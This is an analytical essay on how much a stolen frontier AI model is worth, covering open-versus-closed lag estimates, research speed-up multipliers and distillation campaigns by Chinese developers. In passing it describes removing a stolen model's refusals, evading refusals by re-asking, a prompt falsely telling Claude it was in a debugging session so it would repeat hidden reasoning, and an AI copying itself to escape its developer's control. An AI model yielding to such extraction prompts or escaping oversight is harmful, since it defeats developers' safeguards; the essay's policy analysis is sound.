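Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their reply to Thompson that the argument from slow diffusion does not cover deliberate harm. An attacker can use a model without waiting for a whole organisation to adopt it, so T in the formula above is close to zero and even a short head start is useful. Their reassurance about misuse depends on a separate claim, that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers if society invests in defence.

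Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is from cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human expert could match. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because the owners of a system can examine it more closely than an intruder can. But when worms first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They think AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be most at risk.

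An intelligence agency could strip a stolen model of its refusals and quickly put it to work, because the agency already employs hackers and does not need the rest of the country to change anything. The 2025 essay sets military AI aside as a subject that needs its own analysis. Much of Aschenbrenner's case for protecting weights is military, so the essay leaves that part largely unanswered.

For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the barriers at later stages of an attack. A terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so they want companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biology the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that AI only has to make pathogens easier to design and produce. It adds that states will have such models even if developers keep them from most people. Screening would do little to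 stop a state with its own laboratories, but it could stop a small group with a stolen model if suppliers actually did it.

### AI companies may adopt AI fastest

Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic argument would hold even if AI research became arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. But a company that uses a model to build the next one is also using AI, and may be able to adopt it faster than any other organisation. They say adoption is slow where errors endanger people, regulators must approve changes, and much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Few of these obstacles apply to programmers who build their own tools and can test most of their work on a computer.

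*AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. This is evidence of fast adoption, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is better evidence of that. If a thief's own AI company could put a stolen model to full use within six months, a nine-month head start would be long enough to get the full benefit.

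Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will suddenly take off. They note that AI researchers have often concentrated on popular ideas, and neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have difficulty gaining attention in fields with many papers. Hardware and cost limit progress too. Since AI development already relies heavily on AI, they expect automation to keep increasing gradually. But theft can matter without a sudden takeoff, because even a steady speed-up gives the model's owner the equivalent of extra months of research.

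They could answer that those extra months only produce a better model, which the rest of the country would again adopt slowly. That is a good answer as long as people have to do the adopting, but it would fail if AI systems could redesign a factory's work or learn a ministry's procedures by themselves, because the skilled workforce in Ding's theory would no longer be scarce. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites chess, where a human working with a computer could for a time beat the computer alone but has added nothing since about 2013.

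Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards speed. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The LessWrong reply cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that models had passed the median member of the public and, on a straight-line projection, would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, though that would not yet refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more jobs to consist of instructing and supervising AI. If so, a country with a stolen model would still have to train people for those jobs.

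## How fast a stolen model loses its value

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation depends on rivals matching frontier models "within months". If they can, a thief gains only the months before a rival could have built or downloaded an equally good model. In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies released open-weight models that some Americans took as proof that the American lead was gone, and government testers measured how far the models were behind the frontier.

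### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16. Later that month David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said on a podcast that the model was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". According to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), he ranked it just below Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and argued that the United States should not slow its companies down.

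The words "currently available" excluded Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which the US government was restricting at the time. But in tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government unit that evaluates AI models, GLM-5.2 also did worse than the models Sacks named. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

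| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

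The science questions alone would support Sacks's view, but on PortBench GLM-5.2's programs passed only about half as many of the hidden checks as GPT-5.5's. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that publishes on AI, also quotes a more cautious estimate from Sacks, that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China". This estimate fits CAISI's result much better.

A month after GLM-5.2, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone. The evaluator Arena had ranked Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8 and cost 40 per cent less. Axios also noted that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling its models.

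Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. A week after its release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In a test with 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so with about 20. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it was already dangerous to small, poorly defended organisations.

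Companies that mainly wanted cheap websites had good reason to think that China had caught up. The hacking results and PortBench matter more to a state deciding whether to steal an American model, and China was still well behind on both. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up, although for a year evaluations have consistently put its models behind.

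### How testers turn scores into months

The lag between open and closed models is how long ago the best closed model was only as good as today's best open one. Epoch AI measured it with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

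"Not clearly better" is a test that is generous to open models. The index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months before. Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day by the stricter test, and it fell further behind until a better open model appeared.

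Epoch also found an average gap of eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same data can therefore put the open models four to eight months behind, depending on the method.

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put open models' lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It gave less weight to the network results because it had fewer of them.

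Later estimates are mostly at the upper end of this range or above it. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking in October. Open models were also about seven months behind in September at following furniture assembly in photographs. CAISI had put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall that spring, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the lag could grow to nine months as the United States cut off access to rented chips and companies blocked distillation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.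 Part of that gap comes from recent changes to the index, so the scores are weak evidence that the lag is growing.

All these figures measure how long China took to match a model from last winter, but the value of a theft depends on how long the thief would otherwise take to match the model it could steal today. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 reached the level of GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after OpenAI did. But that level was 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, and Claude Fable 5 already had 60. Z.ai's founder, who had an obvious interest in saying so, said his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027, or roughly half a year after Fable 5 came out. AISI warns that its own figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A stolen model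 that resulted from such a jump could stay valuable for longer than the usual lag suggests.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and some test questions end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. Part of the difference between public and private results may come from how the private tests are run, because testers often use outside hosting companies for open models, and some of these may run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and still found it far behind on PortBench, a private benchmark.

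Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 did badly on it too. Easy tests also make it hard to compare models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1, which left little room to show which was better.

Zvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, goes further and treats an open model's benchmark scores as an upper limit on how good it is. He accepts a lag of four to seven months only if one ignores the Mythos models and GLM-5.2's missing features, such as image understanding. According to Epoch, the lag may also be longer because leading companies do not always release their best models, and Epoch can only count models with enough public results. A thief inside one of these companies could take an unreleased model.

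Some evidence suggests a shorter lag between closed and open models. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best results from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. On the security firm Irregular's test of long hacking tasks, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of the tasks in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 solved some within months, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, although the best closed models were still more reliable. Six months seems a reasonable working estimate of the lag for released models, though the true figure could be further above that than below it.

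### What a thief could do with the weights

The value of those six months depends on what the thief wants. Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* considers seven possible motives. He describes the post as hastily written, and it offers little evidence, but it helps separate uses that a newer model would soon make worthless from uses that it wouldn't.

Selling access to a stolen model is the least promising use of it. Banerjee argues that a country such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it has too few data centres. Even if the model was unreleased, its developer could release it and undercut the thief. He also expects little from selling copies to other governments. Some might pay more than $100 million, but only if they could not download a model nearly as good.

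The summer's releases strengthen both points. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Customers can already download these models legally, so few would pay much for an illegal copy of a slightly better one. A buyer would also need the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At two bytes per weight, one copy would fill the memory of 70 H100 chips.

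A thief might also hope to learn how the company builds its models. Banerjee thinks the weights would reveal little beyond the model's design, unless the company had trained the model on internal documents. In that case, the thief could ask it for the company's secrets. Astral Codex Ten points out that people who download an open-weight model can use it but cannot improve on it the way its developer could. If an activist published the stolen weights, everyone would have the model immediately, but they could probably have downloaded an equivalent some months later anyway.

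Removing a model's safeguards has longer-lasting effects. Even after a better model comes out, a flaw in a hospital's software remains just as easy to exploit until the hospital repairs it. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the flaws they repaired. It did so for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, even though it was months behind the best closed models. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model to break into a network may also still have access years later.

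Stealing a model gives criminals an advantage only until they can download an equally capable open one. The open model GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop attacks, and AISI got round DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Until an equally capable open model is available, a thief can run a stolen American model without the external safeguards that apply to customers. CAISI had switched off those safeguards to measure the American models' full hacking ability.

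AISI describes the period in which open models lag behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. As with Project Glasswing, defenders lose that time against anyone who has stolen the model. This loss does not depend on any forecast about AGI.

An unreleased model that speeds up AI research could be worth still more. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI is secretly using "GPT-8", which makes its research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research by as much and might overtake the leader. The extra research would stay useful after the stolen model became outdated, because it would go into the country's next models. Banerjee adds that an unreleased model that doesn't speed up research may not be much more valuable than any other.

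Banerjee also considers an AI that copies itself to another computer to escape its developer's control. Developing a better model elsewhere would not undo the escape.

### An illustration with a six-month lead

The example in this section is invented, but it shows how much the value of a theft depends on the R&D multiplier. Suppose the leader is 6 months of research ahead when a rival steals the weights of its best model. The leader's multiplier is m and the rival's is k. After another T months, the leader's lead, measured in months of research at the ordinary pace, is

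6 + (m − k) × T

The rival works at the ordinary pace without the stolen model, so k is 1. If it has the model and as many chips as the leader, k equals m. The table shows the lead after six more months.

| Leader's multiplier | Lead without theft | Lead with theft | Lead with theft, if scarce chips hold the thief's multiplier to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.6 months | 6 months | – |
| 5 | 30 months | 6 months | 24 months |

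The theft saves the rival about 18 days' worth of research at a multiplier of 1.1 and two years' worth at a multiplier of 5. If the rival is short of chips, the two years fall to six months, so the leader keeps three quarters of what it would otherwise have lost.

The calculation assumes that the rival steals only the weights and has to discover the leader's unpublished methods for itself, so the original 6 months remain. A rival that stole the methods too could start almost level. The calculation assumes that the rival has staff as good as the leader's and uses the model from the first day. It keeps both multipliers constant for six months, although the leader would use that time to build better models and pull further ahead. It also assumes that the rival gets no help from AI before the theft, which is unrealistic because anyone can download Kimi K3.

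Six months is a sensible period to consider because a rival six months behind would, at its old pace, have a model as good as the stolen one by then. It would get the same help from its own model after that. If its existing models already give it a multiplier of b, the theft therefore gains it about

(k − b) × L

months of research, where L is how long it would otherwise have taken to get an equally good model. The measured lags of four to nine months are rough estimates of L. For an unreleased model, L also includes the time the company has been using it privately. With a multiplier of 5 and no other AI help, three extra months of private use would add 12 months of research to the thief's gain.

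Chip scarcity is a realistic assumption for China. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, even though Chinese companies rent many chips abroad. On that basis alone, it says, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, not six and a half. Stealing a model would worsen the shortage, because the thief needs chips both to run copies of its new AI researcher and to run the experiments they propose. The problem may be smaller than the national totals suggest, since a government could give one project a large share of the country's chips, as China does in *AI 2027*. But the thief's multiplier still seems more likely to be well below the leader's than equal to it.

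### Which multiplier fits the evidence

The best available estimate of the multiplier is roughly 1.7, much closer to 1.1 than to 5. This is based on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with about 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI help. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is added to the original rate of 1. In the illustration, a leader with this multiplier would be 10.2 months ahead after half a year if its model were not stolen, and 6 months ahead if it were.

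A theft in late 2026 could therefore have gained a rival up to about four months of research. That is worth a serious effort by an intelligence service, but it wouldn't decide a race. Four months is probably too high for China. If Chinese companies' own models already gave them a multiplier of 1.4, the gain would fall to less than two months, and a shortage of chips would reduce it further. Nobody has published a reliable multiplier for a Chinese company, so this lower figure is only an example.

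The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain too. METR measured how fast models improved on well-defined tasks, which may not match the speed of research as a whole. The figures also come second-hand, from a report on Aschenbrenner's letter to his investors. Even so, they are more useful than figures for how much of a company's work AI does. Suppose AI does a share a of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their old speed. The multiplier is then

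1 / (1 − a)

An AI that did 90 per cent of the work would make research ten times as fast. Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of its own code, yet METR's estimate of the speedup across Anthropic is far below that. Writing code is only part of research. People still have to decide what to try and check the results, and the chips limit how fast experiments run. AI may also write code that nobody would otherwise have written, which raises its share of the code without saving anyone time.

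By the same formula, a multiplier of 5 would require AI to take over more than 80 per cent of everything that now takes researchers time, including waiting. Aschenbrenner's prediction that Claude will do 95 per cent of Anthropic's research by November 2027 would allow a multiplier of up to 20, if the remaining 5 per cent did not get slower. In Dean's figures for *AI 2027*, the multiplier passes 5 as early as April 2027. If it stays near 1.7, stolen models will continue to lose most of their research value within months, and the longer-lasting danger will be their use without safeguards.

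## Distillation and independent invention as substitutes for theft

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models, and nobody has publicly shown that they stole a frontier model's weights to do it. They may have trained on the American models' answers, invented their own methods, or both. A rival that can get most of a model's abilities through a customer account has less reason to steal its weights, so the value of guarding weights depends partly on how well these substitutes work.

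### What one model can learn from another's answers

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before generating each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues set out in 2015, a "student" model is trained to match all of its "teacher's" probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that this requires access to the teacher's internals, while training on the teacher's finished text does not. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show customers the full probabilities, so a rival has to train on their models' text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to call this "synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

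The distiller starts with a model that it has already trained on ordinary text. It collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. If the student gave a probability of p to the token that the teacher actually wrote, the penalty is

−log p

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 4.6 if the student gave the token a 1 per cent chance and 0.7 if it gave the token a 50 per cent chance. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. The student learns the teacher's style along with its answers, which is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, according to Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

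Distillers especially want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. American companies hide this text or show only a summary, which makes standard distillation infeasible, according to *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026). Distillers have tried to get around this. In one prompt that Anthropic caught, a distiller told Claude it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning exactly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A distiller can also have the teacher model grade the student model's work or write practice tasks for it.

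Distillation does not give the distiller the teacher model's weights, or the data and methods used to produce them. The student model learns only about what the distiller asked the teacher. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that a company keeps to itself.

### How much of the teacher's ability comes across

In a narrow subject, one model can learn nearly all of another's skill from its text alone. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer the mathematical skill of a teacher model, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, to a student model. Training the student on the teacher's written solutions recovered 96 per cent of what they call the teacher's private capability. Training on the teacher's complete probabilities recovered only 56 per cent, even though the student matched them almost perfectly,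 and training on just the highest few recovered 12 per cent. Hiding the probabilities therefore gives a company little protection.

Results can vary greatly with a harder subject or a weaker student model. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model with three billion weights learned from the reasoning of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. When it learned from only questions and final answers, it scored 3 per cent. On harder competition problems, training on questions and final answers alone brought its score to 11 per cent, and the reasoning added between one and five percentage points. The starting scores were so low that some of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format.

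In a larger test, DeepSeek trained several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the output of its own reasoning model, R1, which it released in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Weights active at once | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
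| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The large student kept about nine tenths of the teacher's scores. Epoch AI thinks about four billion tokens are enough for a transfer like this, whereas developers use trillions to train a leading model from scratch. It warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing power. That is a large reduction, but Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the main Chinese developers, combined.

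Distillation also helps less in the later stages of training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked in the model's own attempts at a task, and another model's attempts do not show which of the student's habits to keep. Copied examples mainly help the student reach the point where it sometimes succeeds, because training has nothing to strengthen until then. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that reaching this point is rarely the bottleneck, and that building varied tasks and reliable ways of checking the answers is much harder. Both Beren and Lambert have trained models on other models' output, so they may be inclined to play down the practice. Their technical point agrees with Epoch's, though, and Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

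### From R1 to Kimi K3

Soon after R1 took DeepSeek's app to the top of the iPhone charts, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI published little that outsiders could use to assess the accusation, and Brundage found the evidence inconclusive. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek had been free-riding on American models, Asia Times reports.

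Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days after OpenAI's memo, was much more specific. Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers against set criteria, evasive answers to politically sensitive questions |
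| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

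Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. At his upper figure, DeepSeek's exchanges come to nearly four billion tokens, about as many as Epoch thinks it takes to distil R1, so quantity alone doesn't justify his conclusion about DeepSeek. A better reason for it is that DeepSeek had already had its own reasoning model for a year.

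In a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving about 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and might impose sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). On July 22, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote in a post reproduced by PC Watch that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced American chips,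 according to Schwartz in The Information.

### The agencies' charges and China's denial

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and said DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

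China's Ministry of Commerce had already answered the charges over K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated July 27. Its spokesperson said that the United States had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, since many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) reports that after the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The six companies did not immediately respond to Shepard.

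The strongest evidence for the campaigns is in account records that only the American companies and the agencies can inspect. Outsiders can check the dates in the advisory, and some are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek had already released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It may have used the newer models to train later versions of its models, but then the stated period is wrong. These errors don't clear DeepSeek, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

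The charge about Fable has a similar problem. The agencies write that Moonshot used significant Fable 5 data to train K3, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot released K3, and withdrew it for part of that time on the government's orders. Moonshot's training also had several more stages after the point where copied answers are most useful. According to the research notes *Kimi K3*, the company trained nine specialised versions with reinforcement learning and then merged their skills into one model. Lambert concluded that Fable probably had no impact as a teacher. The Chinese ministry's point about short intervals is a good one here, but it is much weaker against the broader charge, because by Anthropic's count Moonshot had held millions of exchanges with earlier Claude models months before.

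The ministry is also right that American companies learn from Chinese models. When Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, launched its model Inkling in July, it said that the design largely followed DeepSeek-V3 and that the later training began with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so Thinking Machines did not need fraudulent accounts to use one.

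### What Chinese developers worked out for themselves

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation that it is the core of the six companies' work. To support that inference, they would need to compare distillation with the companies' other work. Epoch found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models. A company that mainly copied would have little use for so many experiments.

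Some of the results are public. DeepSeek has published a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing and compares several attempts at the same problem. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot has published a change to its models' design that gave the same performance with 20 per cent less computing in the company's tests. Other developers can test these methods, so they are better evidence than either government's statements.

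DeepSeek's paper on R1 bears directly on the accusation of copying because it describes a version trained with reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning beforehand. Beren calls this method less efficient and slightly wonky, but it worked, so a developer can produce a reasoning model without copying another model's reasoning. It is harder to show that no copied text got in by accident. Beren doubts that Microsoft, which later tried the same approach, managed to keep all the model-written reasoning now on the internet out of its training data.

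Developers can also catch up by reinventing something once they know it is possible. A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed only limited information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch doubts that this can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, since the leaders can copy published ideas too. It also notes that OpenAI and Google made many of the most important advances.

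Distillation has probably been a valuable shortcut for MiniMax and Moonshot, but the public evidence does not show that it is the core of all six companies' work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, even the White House conceded in an April memorandum on distillation that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals and perform comparably only on selected benchmarks.

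### What remains worth stealing

If a rival can get most of a model's value from its answers, strong security for the weights of that model buys less. The model is on sale, the rival can query it from the first day, and within months it will have something nearly as good. The time a thief saves, L in the previous section, includes any months u in which the company uses the model privately. If a rival then needs d months to match the model through distillation and its own research, then

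L = u + d

Suppose a developer uses a model privately for three months before release, and competitors take another six months to match it. A thief who takes the model on its first day gains nine months. If better distillation cuts the competitors' lag to two months, the thief still gains five, including the three months before release when competitors had no outputs to distil.

Even when distillation works well, a public model's weights are worth somewhat more than a distilled copy. The thief gets every ability the model has, including those no distiller thought to ask about, and can read the reasoning that the company hides from customers. The thief can also run the model without the company's external safeguards. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are also unlikely to keep the original's protections, but a distiller gets only the abilities that survive the copying.

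Distillation has one advantage over theft for a company short of chips. The American developer's data centres produce the answers, while a thief has to run the stolen model on its own hardware. Lambert describes access to American models as one of the few ways for Chinese companies to get more computing power, and a much easier one than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit it. Both can be right, because the distiller needs chips to train on the answers but not to produce them. A Chinese company with money and few chips might reasonably choose distillation even if it could steal the weights.

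This also means that good defences against distillation make the weights more attractive to steal. A company could stop distillation completely by keeping its best model for its own staff, and rivals could then obtain such a model only by theft or by months or years of their own work. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that withholding the best American models would set China back only temporarily, and would hurt small independent developers more than large companies with plenty of their own data. For someone who expects gradual diffusion, that is another reason to think no single barrier will hold for long. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research soon will worry most about what happens during the setback, when the company may be using the withheld model to build the next one.

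### The objection that the word "theft" protects incumbents

Distillation doesn't involve taking the weights, and the customer has usually paid for the model's answers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in June that he found it ironic that developers claim fair use when they train on public data and then restrict distillation of their own models. SiliconANGLE adds that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, after a judge found that it had illegally downloaded millions of books. Elon Musk has admitted in court that xAI trained models on OpenAI's output.

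The restrictions also apply to American competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build rival models, so an American start-up may train on Kimi's output but not on Claude's. The investment firm Sequoia Capital makes this complaint in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, and it stands to gain if the start-ups it funds can train on output from better models. Lambert objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it lumps an ordinary technique together with fraud and broken terms of service. He fears that this confusion is producing laws that would hurt American companies building on Chinese models, according to bayesiansapien's summary, *The Distillation Panic* (2026).

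Kratsios wrote that distillation is legitimate when it makes smaller, more efficient models, but that large-scale covert distillation of proprietary American technology is unacceptable, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). An article in Just Security argues that the government has its own interest in keeping these abilities from China's military, regardless of the companies' profits. This is a better justification than lost sales, but it applies to fewer cases. It supports action against covert campaigns that could strengthen a foreign military, but not against an American start-up that learns from a model it pays for. Using fraudulent accounts is also misconduct, even if learning from another model's answers isn't theft.

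### Measures against distillation

Companies can make distillation slower and more expensive. The three agencies recommend looking for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. They also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

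When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it silently altered the model's answers to people it suspected of distillation. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations without their knowing. Anthropic apologised and began visibly passing such requests to Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026). A visible measure is fairer to customers, but distillers can also see when to change accounts.

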